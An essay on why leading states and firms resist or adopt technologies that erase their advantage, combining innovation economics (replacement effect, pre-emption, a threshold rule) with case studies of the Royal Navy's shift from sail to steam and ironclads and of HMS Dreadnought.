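# Why dominant powers resist or embrace technologies that would reset their lead

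## The choice a leader faces when a new technology devalues its lead

States and companies that lead in a technology usually hold a large stock of equipment built for the way things work now, such as warships, warheads, rockets or trained AI models. Sometimes a new technology makes much of this stock worth less. Steam did this to sailing fleets, and reusable rockets are doing it to single-use ones. The leader often has the most money and the best engineers to adopt the new technology, but it also has the most to lose from it.

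Economists have argued about how leaders respond to technologies that threaten their lead since Joseph Schumpeter wrote of "creative destruction", the process in which innovation brings down one temporary monopoly and sets up another. Military historians study how great powers respond when a new weapon makes their old ones obsolete. Sometimes, as in the popular version of the story, the leader clings to what it has and a more ambitious rival overtakes it. Other leaders have introduced the new weapon themselves, let a rival try it first and then built more of it, or asked everyone to agree not to build it. The companies that train the most capable AI models, and the governments of the countries where they work, now face a version of the same choice, since a better way of building models, or a good model that anyone can download, could reduce the value of what they have spent billions on.

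### Leaders, followers and resets

The *leader* is the state, navy or firm that is ahead in the current generation of a technology. A *follower* is a rival that is behind in that generation and could gain from a change of generation. A *reset* is a technical change that makes much of the leader's accumulated advantage worth less, so that rivals start closer to level with it. The old leader may still have substantial advantages after a reset, and what it should do depends heavily on how large they are.

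Followers care about resets because a reset can give them a chance in a race that might otherwise be hopeless. Economists model such races with firms that build up research experience until one of them wins a patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out unless it has some prospect of becoming the favourite, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Gilbert's (2006) survey of the economics of competition and innovation, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which needs no extra sail as long as it can block the other boats' wind.

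A leading power has both a stock of finished things, such as ships, missiles, launch vehicles and trained AI models, and the capacity to make new ones, which includes shipyards, engineers, tax revenue, computing power and organisations that can finish large projects. A reset destroys much of the value of the stock but may leave the capacity intact, in which case the leader begins the new race with an outdated fleet and the best shipyards in the world. The Second World War shows how much capacity can count for. German armies won quickly in Poland and France by combining tanks with aircraft. By the end of the war, as Overy (2024) points out in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, the Allies had all adopted the method, with far more tanks and aircraft. Their greater industrial capacity helped them overcome Germany's head start.

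A leader's capacity to build does not always carry over to a new technology. When ships are no longer made of timber, a shipyard whose workers know only timber is nearly as outdated as the ships it is building. Whether a reset spares the leader's capacity has to be checked in each case.

### Four things a leader can do

A leader that expects a new technology to reset its lead can try to discourage it by declining to fund it, calling it useless or barbaric, refusing licences, or buying the invention and leaving it unused. These measures cost little and work as long as followers need the leader's money, permission or example, but they don't stop a follower that can build the technology unaided.

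The leader can also let a rival go first, watch what goes wrong, then use its greater capacity to overtake. Britain's nineteenth-century navy is the usual example. This works only if the leader has warning and enough time to act on it. *Disruptive Timing* models an entrant that chooses when to enter and an established firm that chooses whether and when to switch. The entrant's timing can make the established firm respond late or not at all. Experience can also slow a leader down. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm with a lot of accumulated knowledge relies on it and spends less than the firm behind, which closes the gap.

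The leader can also adopt the new technology first. If it does so because a rival otherwise would, this is called *pre-emption*. The leader deliberately writes off part of its own stock early in exchange for a head start in the new generation.

The remaining option is a *freezing agreement*, a treaty or understanding that limits the technology and may thereby preserve the current ranking. Followers can see this too, so they will want something in return for signing. Overy thinks it would make more sense for states to collaborate and scale down military research, but says they do not because no state can risk falling behind, even one that has no wish for war.

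A leader can do several of these at once. It may have good reason to play down a weapon's value in public while its own designers work on it.

### Why a monopolist might hold back

Economists have analyzed the choice between holding back and going first most carefully for firms. In their analysis, the leader is a monopolist, called the incumbent, and the follower is a company that wants to enter the market, called the entrant. Suppose the incumbent's future profits are worth a total of 100 units today, and a new technology could lead to the following results.

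| What happens | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody brings in the new technology | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent brings it in and keeps its monopoly | 120 | 0 |
| The entrant brings it in and the two share the market | 30 | 50 |

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist protected from entry has a weak incentive to innovate. If a new technology raises its earnings from 100 to 120, it gains only 20, because the other 100 replaces money it was already making. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the *replacement effect*. An outsider has no old profits to lose, so everything it earns is a gain. It earns 50 if it has to share the market, and 120 if the innovation is *drastic*, Arrow's term for a technology so much better that the old one cannot compete. Research that costs 40 is therefore worth doing for the outsider but not for the incumbent, even when the incumbent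 would earn more from the result.

The replacement effect weakens with time. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) shows that a leader's research spending rises as its patent nears expiry, because less of the old profit remains to protect. Similarly, a navy that was about to scrap its ships anyway should lose little when a new type makes them obsolete.

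Arrow proved his result for processes that make the same product more cheaply. It can fail for new products, because the incumbent may be able to sell the old and new products side by side. Gilbert reports a model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which the monopolist does this, sorts its customers by what they will pay, and gains more from the innovation than a newcomer could. In *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist has a stronger incentive than an innovator who would have to compete with the old product's seller, if and only if the new product is better. These exceptions depend on the old product still selling. If the innovation makes it obsolete for everybody, the newcomer again has the stronger incentive, and a severe reset comes close to that case.

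### Why a threatened monopolist might go first

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from rivals, whatever it does. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what changes when another firm can get the new technology. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and the firm that spends more on research is certain to get it. The entrant would gain 50 by winning. The incumbent would earn 120 if it won and 30 if it lost, so winning is worth 90 to it, and it will outspend the entrant.

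The ranking does not depend on these particular numbers. The incumbent's stake exceeds the entrant's by 40 (90 − 50), which is also how much more a monopolist earns (120) than the two competitors earn together (30 + 50 = 80). Competition pushes prices down, so two rivals usually earn less together than one firm would alone, and the incumbent can spend up to the difference on keeping the entrant out.

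The incumbent still ends up worse off than if nobody had thought of the new technology. To win, it has to spend a little more than 50, which leaves it with about 70 instead of 100. Pre-emption reduces its loss from 70 to about 30.

Gilbert, looking back more than twenty years later, lists the conditions the result needs. The highest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must shut everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. Suppose instead that either of two technologies would let the entrant in. To keep it out, the incumbent must win both, at a little over 50 each. That would cost more than 100 to protect 90, so the incumbent does better to let the entrant in.

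Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that research does not work like an auction, because spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Until somebody makes the discovery, the incumbent keeps collecting its old profits. Doing a little less research lowers its chance of winning, but it also lengthens the time it can expect to collect those profits. An entrant with no existing profits gains nothing by waiting.

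As a rough calculation, let p be the chance that the entrant will get the new technology if the incumbent does not. Innovating is worth 90 to the incumbent if it prevents the entrant from taking a share of the market, and only Arrow's 20 otherwise. The average is 20 + 70p, which exceeds the entrant's 50 only when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the innovation is drastic, so that whoever gets it earns 120 and the other firm earns nothing, the incumbent's average gain is 20 + 100p, which is less than the entrant's 120 unless p is 1. In Reinganum's full model, where discoveries arrive at random over time, the incumbent also invests less than the entrant when the innovation is drastic, and in some cases when it is not. Reinganum (1985), in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, extended the argument to a series of inventions, each better than the last. Each invention creates a temporary monopolist,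 which has less incentive than its challengers to find the next one.

In some cases the incumbent still pre-empts the entrant. Gilbert notes that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to find plausible numbers under which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. Gilbert and Newbery also replied in 1984 that their model differed from Reinganum's in more than the role of luck. Their incumbent could commit to a research budget before the entrant chose one, whereas Reinganum's two firms chose at the same time.

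Hard disk drives offer a test of how these forces compare. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, fitted a model of competing manufacturers to data from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt the newcomers and a substantial cost advantage over them, which is a firm's version of capacity, but they were still slower to innovate. Igami attributes at least 57 per cent of the gap to their reluctance to reduce sales of their own older drives. This estimate covers only one industry and depends on the accuracy of the model.

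Stephen Salant (1982) raised a different objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, arguing that the result rests on an unstated assumption that patents cannot be sold. Suppose the entrant wins the patent. The two firms would earn 80 between them if they competed, while one firm controlling both technologies would earn 120, so they have 40 to gain from a deal. If they split that gain evenly, the incumbent buys exclusive rights for 70. Since the incumbent knows at the research stage that it could buy the patent for 70 if it lost, winning is worth 70 to it instead of 90. Winning is also worth 70 to the entrant, so the incumbent has no edge, and the patent goes to whichever firm can do the research more cheaply.

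Gilbert and Newbery replied that a firm able to buy patents can also buy a rival's researchers and equipment, and use those to pre-empt competitors. Competition law may block either purchase. Still, *Creative Destruction and Productive Preemption* presents data on patents granted to small firms and individuals which suggest that high-quality inventions are sold under competing bids. This option is much less available to states, because no government can count on buying a rival's new weapon and being its only owner.

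### A rule for when to go first

Although these models disagree, in all of them an incumbent has more reason to adopt a new technology when someone else is likely to. That suggests a simple rule, though it heavily simplifies the choice to one leader, one rival, one decision and a single number for how well off the leader ends up.

Let V_old be the leader's position if nobody moves, V_first its position if it moves first (with the costs of moving taken off), and V_second its position if a rival moves first. Let p be the chance that a rival will move if the leader holds back. Going first gives the leader V_first. Holding back gives it V_old with chance 1 − p and V_second with chance p, which averages out at V_old − p × (V_old − V_second). Going first is better when

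p > (V_old − V_first) / (V_old − V_second)

The numerator is what the leader gives up by moving when it might not have needed to, and the denominator is the damage if a rival moves first. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent has 100 if nobody moves, about 70 after paying for the patent, and 30 if it loses. Its threshold is therefore (100 − 70)/(100 − 30), or about 0.43. The rough version of Reinganum's argument gives the same threshold because both compare the incumbent's stake with the 50 that the entrant would spend.

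Suppose a leader's position is 100 if no one moves, 70 if it moves first and 40 if a rival does. The threshold is 30/60, or 0.5, so the leader should go first if it thinks a rival is more likely than not to move. If the same leader has fast shipyards, it can recover from a rival's head start and end up at 65 instead of 40. The threshold then rises to 30/35, about 0.86, so the leader can wait even with fairly strong evidence that a rival is about to move. If quick building brought its position after moving second up to 70 or more, it should never go first, because it would do at least as well by moving second.

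Waiting can be a sensible policy for a leader with spare capacity to build the new technology, but it would be a blunder for a leader without it. Judging a leader's decision to wait therefore requires knowing how fast it could have built the technology.

The rule takes p as given, but leaders can influence it. They can try to lower it by discouraging the technology or by agreeing with rivals to freeze it, which works to the extent that each side expects the others to keep the agreement. Fast shipyards help the leader catch up, and they also lower p, since a follower that expects to be overtaken in a few years has less reason to start. But a leader that visibly prepares to go first may frighten a follower into starting sooner.

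Leaders can't know p, the chance that the rival will move, so they have to estimate it from limited intelligence and from what the rival stands to gain. The rival often stands to gain a lot from a reset, and if it has only a small stock of the old technology, it loses little by moving. If its position is 40 when nobody moves and 55 when it moves first, only a lack of money or skill, or fear of the leader's response, will hold it back.

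A real leader can also hold back this year, keep a design ready, and reconsider next year. That makes holding back somewhat more attractive than the formula implies, provided the warning comes early enough to act on.

### What changes when the leader is a state

A firm cares how much it earns, but a navy cares mostly about how it compares with the navies it might have to fight. Suppose the leader's fleet has a fighting strength of 100 and the follower's has 50, and a new type of ship would raise these to 150 and 140. A firm would gladly accept a similar rise in earnings, even if its rival gained more. The leading navy would have more firepower than ever, but its lead would shrink from 50 to 10.

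For a state, then, the three Vs have to measure relative standing, so part of Gilbert and Newbery's argument no longer holds. Their incumbent outbids the entrant because competition shrinks the total that the two can earn, but in a pure contest for rank the total is fixed. If the leader has 70 per cent of the naval power in some sea, and a move by the follower would bring both to 50, the leader stands to lose 20 points and the follower to gain 20. Neither has more at stake, so the outcome depends on who can build the new technology. Real rivalries are not quite zero-sum, since an arms race can leave both sides poorer.

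Going first also benefits a state less than it benefits the firm in the model. Gilbert and Newbery's patent gives perfect protection forever, whereas a state that launches a new weapon gets a head start only until its rivals copy it. Overy calls this the game of "catch-up" and thinks the large American lead in precision weapons, so visible after the Soviet collapse, is now small at best. A follower navy also doesn't have to compensate the leader, as follower firms do in Parra's model. There, strong patents make followers pay for the profits they destroy, which can leave them with less reason to innovate than the leader throughout a patent's life.

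Firms and governments both have factions, but a firm's factions share profit as a common measure. In a government, a treasury may like a new weapon because it is cheap, while officers who have spent their careers with the old weapon judge the new one by the old one's standards. *Adaptive Acquisitions* (Odom 2014), a student paper from the US Air Force's staff college, gives stealth aircraft as an example. In the 1970s the Air Force preferred to spend its money on flying lower and faster with the B-1 bomber, and the first stealth prototype came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency. The United States was still the first country to adopt stealth, so resistance from one military service is weak evidence that the country as a whole is resisting.

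The mismatch is wider between a company and its country. When the entrant in the table enters the market, the incumbent's earnings fall from 100 to 30. If the entrant comes from the same country, that country's firms still earn 80 together, its customers probably pay less, and it is still ahead in the technology. If the entrant is foreign, the country keeps only the 30. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon argued in their model of leapfrogging that whole nations can lose a lead this way. A government may therefore welcome a domestic newcomer, and even fund one, while its own largest supplier would go to great lengths to keep that newcomer out.

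## The Royal Navy's move from sail to steam

In the 1820s Britain had the largest sailing navy in the world, so it had more to lose than any other state from an engine that could move a warship without wind. The British navy is the leader in this case, and France is the follower. Popular histories often reduce the story to one sentence, which rests on thin evidence and is a poor guide to what the Admiralty, the board that ran the navy, did in the twenty years after 1828. War History Online's *Why the World's Greatest Naval Power Opposed the Use of Steam Ships*, for example, quotes the Admiralty as warning that year that steam would strike "a fatal blow at the naval supremacy of the Empire".

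### A refusal about a mail boat

The earliest printed source for Lord Melville's statement that the Admiralty had a duty to discourage steam vessels appears to be Briggs's *Naval Administrations 1827 to 1892*, published in 1897. Sir John Briggs had spent 44 years at the Admiralty and retired as its chief clerk. In his account, the Colonial Office asked for a steamer to carry mail between Malta and the Ionian Islands. Melville, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), refused in a minute he wrote himself, arguing that steam threatened British supremacy at sea and that other departments would soon want steamers too. Parliament was cutting naval spending at the time, so the second reason may have mattered as much as the first.

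Briggs calls his version a "brief summary" of the minute, so the famous words may be his own. He doesn't date the minute. His chapter covers September 1828 to November 1830, and later writers seem to have taken the year 1828 from its opening. He dictated the book to his wife in old age, when his sight was failing, and some of its details are wrong. For example, he gives Melville's predecessor, the Duke of Clarence, ten months in office, while the naval historian Roger Knight gives fifteen.

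Briggs also disliked the people he was describing. He accused Melville of "retrograde proclivities" and mocked Melville's senior admiral, Sir George Cockburn, for grumbling that steam had put an end to clean decks. Knight thinks Briggs's account still dominates writing about the period. More recent historians have been kinder to Melville. Hore (2000), in *Lord Melville, the Admiralty and the Coming of Steam Navigation*, argues that the Admiralty embraced modern technology.

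Melville may well have written something like this, since Briggs was a young clerk in the building at the time and the fear was reasonable. But if it was a policy, it didn't last long. In February and March 1830, with Melville still in office, the naval steamer Meteor made a trial mail voyage from Falmouth to Corfu and back, calling at Malta and Zante, according to the ship history *METEOR HMP*. Notices collected in RootsWeb's *Mediterranean Mail Packets* show that by July several small Admiralty steamers had been carrying the Mediterranean mails, and that larger ones were about to replace them.

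### Paddles, screws and iron

By then the navy had been using steam for almost a decade. It built its first steamship, the Comet, in 1821 to tow sailing ships when the wind was against them. According to Brown's *The Navy's Industrial Revolution*, the steamer Lightning went with an expedition to Algiers in 1824, and during the 1830s steamers grew large enough to carry useful guns. Most of the navy's ships lay in reserve in those years, but the steamers stayed at sea almost continuously, stopping every three years or so for new boilers. Admirals wrote home asking for more. *Our Paddle-Wheel Steam Navy*, a list from a Victorian magazine, records that the Admiralty converted sailing vessels to steam in 1826, 1827 and 1829. The last two, the African and the Columbia, were probably converted after Melville's minute.

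Early steamers increased the value of the sailing fleet, because a tug could bring a becalmed battleship out of harbour. They could not replace the battleship, then called a ship of the line, which fought by firing long rows of guns from its sides. A paddle steamer's wheels took up the middle of each side, leaving less room for guns. HMS Terrible, one of the largest paddle warships, carried 16 guns, while Nelson's Victory had 100. Engines and fuel were also heavy. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, puts the machinery and coal of HMS Gorgon, begun in 1835, at about 40 per cent of the ship's weight.

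Some officers hoped that a few very heavy guns, fired from far away, would make up for the missing rows of guns. When the navy tested this in perfect weather, its gunnery school's crew hit a stationary target 3,000 yards away with about one shot in ten. Breemer adds that an enemy could easily wreck the paddle wheels. Brown disagrees, citing at least two ships that lost a wheel and kept most of their speed. Even if Brown is right, the shortage of guns was enough to keep the sailing battleship in service, so the Admiralty's decision to keep building it in the 1830s is weak evidence of prejudice against steam.

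The screw propeller removed the main obstacle to steam because it works underwater at the stern, where shot can hardly reach it, and leaves the sides free for guns. Two inventors, John Ericsson and Francis Petit Smith, offered designs to the Admiralty after 1836. Ericsson's went to the Surveyor of the Navy, Sir William Symonds, who turned it down, while Smith's went to the Steam Department, which was much keener. The Admiralty borrowed Smith's ship Archimedes, raced it against the fastest paddle mail boats, and decided to build a screw warship of its own, HMS Rattler.

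Rattler began trials in 1843. Nobody had a theory that could predict how a propeller would perform, so in 1844 the navy tried propellers from five manufacturers in 28 runs. In 1845 it raced Rattler against a similar paddle ship, HMS Alecto, and then tied the two stern to stern for a tug of war, which Rattler won. Brown points out that the Admiralty had already ordered six screw frigates (warships one size below a battleship) and several smaller vessels before the contest, which many histories credit with overcoming its doubts about the screw. He thinks the contest was a publicity exercise that favoured the screw, since Rattler had the more powerful engines. In 1846 two old 74-gun sailing ships entered service with engines and screws as the world's first steam battleships.

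The Admiralty was even more enthusiastic about iron, and this time it moved too soon. The Nemesis, an iron gunboat belonging to the East India Company, had done very well in the First Opium War, surviving many hits. Such reports led the navy to order five large iron frigates. Then gunners at Woolwich fired at iron plates, and both the shot and the plates broke into lethal splinters. Slower shot, like that from a distant enemy, tore jagged holes that a crew could hardly patch. After more tests in 1850, Captain Chads of the gunnery school concluded that iron was "not a suitable material for ships of war". The navy sold the iron frigates or turned them into troopships.

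The Woolwich trial results differed so much from experience in battle that people later suspected fraud. In 1986 John Bird, a scientist at a British defence laboratory, tested iron from HMS Warrior and found a better explanation: the metal became brittle when cooled below a temperature somewhere between 10 and 20°C. Iron ships had fought in warm seas, and the first Woolwich trials took place in December. Engineers did not properly understand this effect until after the Second World War, so the Admiralty made a sensible decision on the evidence it had. The trials left its politicians and officers wary of iron ships, which mattered when France brought out an armoured one.

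### Napoléon and Gloire

France challenged the British lead twice, first with the Napoléon, which the engineer Stanislas Dupuy de Lôme proposed in 1847. Britain's first steam battleships were conversions that relied mainly on sail. The Napoléon, which entered service in 1852, was the first battleship designed from the start to rely mainly on steam. Britain answered that year with HMS Agamemnon, a very similar ship, and based about 13 more on it.

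Both navies also put engines into old hulls. *Our Screw Steam Navy*, a magazine list, includes the Royal George, which Britain built as a sailing ship in 1827 and converted in 1853. Britain led in steam battleships by 1858, but Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, calls the lead "precarious". The French also had almost twice as much ship timber in store, 133,000 loads to 70,000. Britain won the race in wooden steam battleships only after another burst of building and conversion in 1858 and 1859, shortly before wooden battleships lost most of their value.

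The second challenge came out of the Crimean War of 1853–56. Russian shells destroyed a wooden Turkish fleet at Sinope, and French floating batteries with four-inch iron plates later withstood heavy fire from a Russian fort. In March 1858 France ordered Gloire, a steam frigate with a wooden hull and iron armour from end to end, which entered service in August 1860. Britain ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859 and completed it in October 1861. Warrior was almost twice as large as Gloire and had an iron hull as well as iron armour. Each ship took about 29 months from order to completion, so Britain remained about 14 months behind.

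France ordered ten more ironclads in November 1860. Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* lists dates for the British and French ships, which allow a rough comparison. The table counts the sea-going ironclads in Lambert's main lists and leaves out floating batteries, two British turret ships for coastal work, and the small ironclads that Lambert mentions only in notes.

| End of year | French ironclads in service | British ironclads completed |
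|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 |

The balance of orders shifted faster than the balance of finished ships. By the end of 1860 France had ordered 16 of these ironclads and Britain four. Britain ordered eleven more during 1861, while France ordered none. Five of the eleven were wooden battleships that Britain was already building with seasoned timber and could cover in armour, which saved time. Britain ordered the conversion of one of them, the Royal Oak, six months after France ordered the Provence, the first of its ten new ironclads, but had it in service 20 months before the French ship.

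Lambert thinks that Britain had undisputed superiority by 1864. The case for this rests more on quality than on numbers, since France was briefly ahead again in numbers in 1865. British armour plate was at least a quarter stronger than French plate, and by about 1863 the navy had a gun that could pierce any French armour, while France was still using old guns with rifling added. Britain built some ships slowly, ordering HMS Valiant in January 1861 and finishing it in September 1868. Fuller describes disputes with private shipbuilders over late delivery and extra charges. But by the mid-1860s Britain had less reason to hurry, because the French emperor, Napoleon III, had lost interest in the race.

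### Was waiting a policy?

Historians often describe British practice in this period as letting a rival go first and then outbuilding it. There is good evidence that some officials thought this way. When France began Gloire, Sir Baldwin Walker, Symonds's successor as Surveyor, wrote that he had often advised against important changes in warship design, because a country with so large a navy had no interest in making its own ships obsolete until foreign powers forced it to. He said that moment had now come. Lambert goes further and says Britain "deliberately allowed the French to make the running" because it could outbuild them if necessary. The Admiralty had a design for an ironclad frigate ready by March 1858, the month France ordered Gloire, but did not want to start an arms race.

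Fast shipyards make waiting safer, as the threshold rule implies, but Britain also needed good warning of what France was building, which it had. The French did little to hide their ships because they were meant to impress London, and British attachés sent home detailed drawings.

Other evidence suggests that Britain's delay was less deliberate than it later seemed. Walker had at first played down the French ironclads, predicting that they would be unstable in heavy seas and that better guns would defeat their armour. Sir John Pakington, the First Lord, was "mortified and vexed" when he learned how far the French had got, and promised to recover lost ground. That reaction would be unusual for someone carrying out a plan. Walker was also explaining why the navy had to change course, and a long-standing policy of waiting made a better explanation than a mistaken forecast.

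The policy does not fit the 1840s either. Britain was first with steam battleships and ordered large iron warships early, though no French ship had forced it to. The clearest case of deliberate waiting came after Warrior. The Duke of Somerset, who became First Lord in June 1859, held back from large orders until the navy could try Warrior at sea. In February 1861 his admirals asked to order ten new iron ships and convert ten old sailing ships. He waited until May and June, then chose instead to convert half-built battleships, which would last longer than the old ships and needed no extra money from Parliament. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, backed him.

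### What waiting cost

Britain was exposed while it lagged behind France in ironclads. Somerset's admirals warned in early 1861 that France might control the English Channel by the spring of 1862. By the end of May 1862, France had five sea-going ironclads in service and Britain had two. Britain still had its large wooden fleet, and no attack came. Lambert says that naval weakness also limited what Palmerston could do about Italy in 1859, and that the French ambassador threatened British dockyards in 1860 to win support over the Balkans.

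The public reacted with an invasion scare. William Gladstone, the finance minister, raised income tax from five pence in the pound (of 240 pence) to nine in 1859 and ten in 1860. The government planned to spend £10–11 million on forts around the main dockyards, but very little of the work was finished when Palmerston died in 1865. Lambert argues that Palmerston never thought the ironclads a serious threat and encouraged the scare to raise money for defence. Fuller thinks the navy's own alarm was sincere. Both could be true, since Palmerston and the admirals had different reasons to worry.

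Switching to ironclads added little to naval spending, which rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861. Britain ordered about four ironclads a year for roughly £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000, so the switch added at most about £400,000 a year. Most of the navy's money went on crews, many of them in China and other distant places. Some ships did go over budget, and Warrior's cost per ton rose from an estimated £31.5 to more than £42.

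Gladstone and the radical politician Richard Cobden wanted a naval agreement with France, but Palmerston refused anything that would limit Britain's freedom to build. In July 1861 Parliament discussed fixing the number of British ironclads at twice the French. Palmerston imagined the French emperor cheerfully agreeing, asking for 20 or 24, and telling the British to build their 40 or 48 but not to expect him to wait. An agreed ratio would not have changed how quickly each side could build.

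### What steam destroyed and what it strengthened

Some French officers saw steam as a chance to cancel Britain's main advantages. In 1822 Henri-Joseph Paixhans, an artillery officer, proposed a fleet of small steamers with guns that fired explosive shells. He argued that such ships would need few experienced sailors, so Britain's large seafaring population would no longer decide wars at sea. He was partly right, because skill with sails and wind lost much of its value in battle. Britain could no longer rely on a reserve fleet of sailing ships. Victory was 40 years old when it fought at Trafalgar, but no battleship of the ironclad age was likely to stay useful for so long. Steam also let warships come close to shore and attack dockyards that forts and difficult waters had protected. But Breemer points out that trained crews became more important after the age of sail.

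Steam made much of what Britain had besides ships more valuable. Steam warships needed coal, engines and iron, and Britain was the world's largest coal producer. In 1858 it made more than four times as much pig iron as France, and its private yards already built iron ships. Lambert says that only Britain could choose between wooden and iron hulls for a large fleet. Breemer doubts that a shortage of iron explains Gloire's wooden hull, since French industry made far more than the ship needed. He thinks it at least as likely that Dupuy de Lôme gave three of the first four French ironclads wooden hulls and the Couronne an iron one to try out different designs and building methods. Whatever the reason, nine of the ten French ships ordered in 1860 had wooden hulls, and the British could build iron ones in much greater numbers.

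Even so, this strength did not carry over automatically. The government could not build large iron ships in its own dockyards until it re-equipped Chatham, which began HMS Achilles in 1861. In the 1870s French steel was better than British, and the navy's chief designer went to France to buy it for his first steel ships. In 1865 Britain went back to guns that loaded from the front, and it kept them for about 15 years while its rivals improved guns that loaded from the back. Breemer blames poor steel, accidents with early guns, and a navy with no clear idea of what its ships were for. In those cases the navy followed its rivals without having chosen to wait for them. Deliberate or not, following remained the usual British practice until Admiral John Fisher built HMS Dreadnought.

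## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

In October 1905 the British navy, still the largest in the world, began building HMS Dreadnought at Portsmouth dockyard without waiting for a rival to build a ship like it first. Admiral Sir John Fisher had become First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, a year earlier. Dreadnought was so far ahead of existing battleships that people soon sorted the world's battleships into "dreadnoughts" and "pre-dreadnoughts". The British navy is the leader in this case, and the follower is Germany, which had been building up its fleet since the 1890s, mostly under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz.

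The two popular accounts of HMS Dreadnought are each only partly right, and historians have argued about both for more than forty years. In one, Fisher foolishly wiped out Britain's lead and let Germany start level. In the other, he saw the German danger early and beat Germany to a ship that somebody was bound to build.

### Ten heavy guns, turbines and 21 knots

According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, a typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns in two turrets, along with various lighter guns, and could steam at 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets and no medium guns. Eight of the ten could fire to the same side, twice as many as on an older ship. Using one size of heavy gun also made aiming easier. Gunners corrected their range by watching where shells hit the water, and at a distance they struggled to tell the splashes of different-sized shells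 apart.

Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines. The piston engines in older ships often broke down if run at full speed for long, but Dreadnought's turbines could sustain almost 21 knots. A faster fleet can choose whether to fight and at what distance. Older battleships could not join such a fleet without slowing it down, so they lost value even as support for the new ships.

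Britain had the most to lose from a reset in naval power. Since 1889 it had tried to keep a navy at least equal to any other two combined, a policy known as the two-power standard. Sir William White, the navy's former chief designer, compared the main navies in early 1909, when almost all the world's armoured warships were still of pre-Dreadnought design. *The British Navy*, a report in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, gives his count as 41 armoured ships for the United States, 40 for France and 32 for Germany. Britain was well ahead of the United States and France combined, even without its obsolescent ships.

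Germany also lost some of its capacity to build battleships. Seligmann points out in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that many German slipways big enough for the older battleships were too small for the new ones.

### Plans for similar ships abroad

Arthur Marder, whose volumes on the Fisher years shaped the subject from the 1960s, thought that Fisher built Dreadnought to meet the growing German fleet, and that other navies would soon have built such a ship anyway. Good evidence supports the second point. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for an ideal British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American officer, Homer Poundstone, proposed a ship with twelve 11-inch guns. Angus Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, thinks Fisher must have known of both. Japan began the Satsuma five months before Britain began Dreadnought, according to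 The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*. The Satsuma's designers wanted heavy guns of one size, but the finished ship had guns of mixed sizes.

Neither the Japanese nor the American navy was Britain's main worry. Japan was an ally, and the United States built slowly. It began its first two dreadnoughts, the South Carolina and the Michigan, in December 1906 and did not finish them until early 1910.

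Germany, the rival that mattered in Marder's account, was not close to building an all-big-gun battleship. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that its naval yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905, though they had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903. Tirpitz resisted more powerful battleships because their cost might break up the political coalition behind his fleet, and his navy ignored intelligence about Dreadnought. Some navy was going to build such a ship within about five years, but it is hard to argue that Fisher was pre-empting Germany.

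### Money and ammunition

Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that money drove the change. Britain could no longer afford all the warships its commitments seemed to require. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, told his admirals to stop drawing up ideal plans and then looking for the funds, and instead to say, "Here is a sovereign; How much can we squeeze out of it" (a sovereign was a one-pound coin).

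By the Admiralty's figures, Dreadnought was an economical way to buy heavy guns. The Admiralty put its cost at £1,680,000, 12 per cent more than the roughly £1,500,000 for each ship of the Lord Nelson class, the last of the older type. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns to a Lord Nelson's four, though the Lord Nelsons also had many lighter guns. White thought the official figure was far too low, because the navy must have charged some of the parts to earlier budgets. Critics in the naval press calculated that three medium-sized battleships cost the same as two large ones and had more firepower in total.

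Fisher himself seems to have believed in the savings. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, his January 1907 policy summary treated cost effectiveness as the ship's main advantage. This explains why he wanted more firepower for each pound spent, but explains less well why he would accept the cost of replacing a whole battle fleet, unless he expected to replace it with something cheaper.

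Charles Fairbanks suggested in 1991 that Fisher wanted fewer sizes of gun because carrying so many made ammunition expensive to supply and fire difficult to control. Ross agrees that this probably mattered at least as much as the guns' performance. But any single size would have solved these problems. Fisher had long liked lighter guns that fired quickly. His old flagship, HMS Renown, had 10-inch guns and was about two knots faster than heavier battleships of its time. He seems to have settled on 12-inch guns only after his advisers persuaded him that they could fire quickly and accurately enough.

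### The ship Fisher wanted more

Ross thinks Fisher's real aim was the battlecruiser, which was as large as a battleship and had equally heavy guns, but was faster and had thinner armour. Squadrons of battlecruisers would protect trade and colonies around the world, while submarines and other torpedo craft guarded Britain's own waters. Nicholas Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote about the ironclads) developed the fullest version of this argument, in which Fisher no longer relied on a battle fleet to stop an invasion.

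The 1905–06 budget supports Ross. It provided for one battleship and four armoured cruisers. The government later dropped one of the cruisers, and the other three became the first battlecruisers, the Invincible class. In a May 1904 paper, Fisher asked what use the existing kind of battleship was and answered "NONE!" Yet the same paper listed a 21-knot battleship among the four main types of ship the navy needed.

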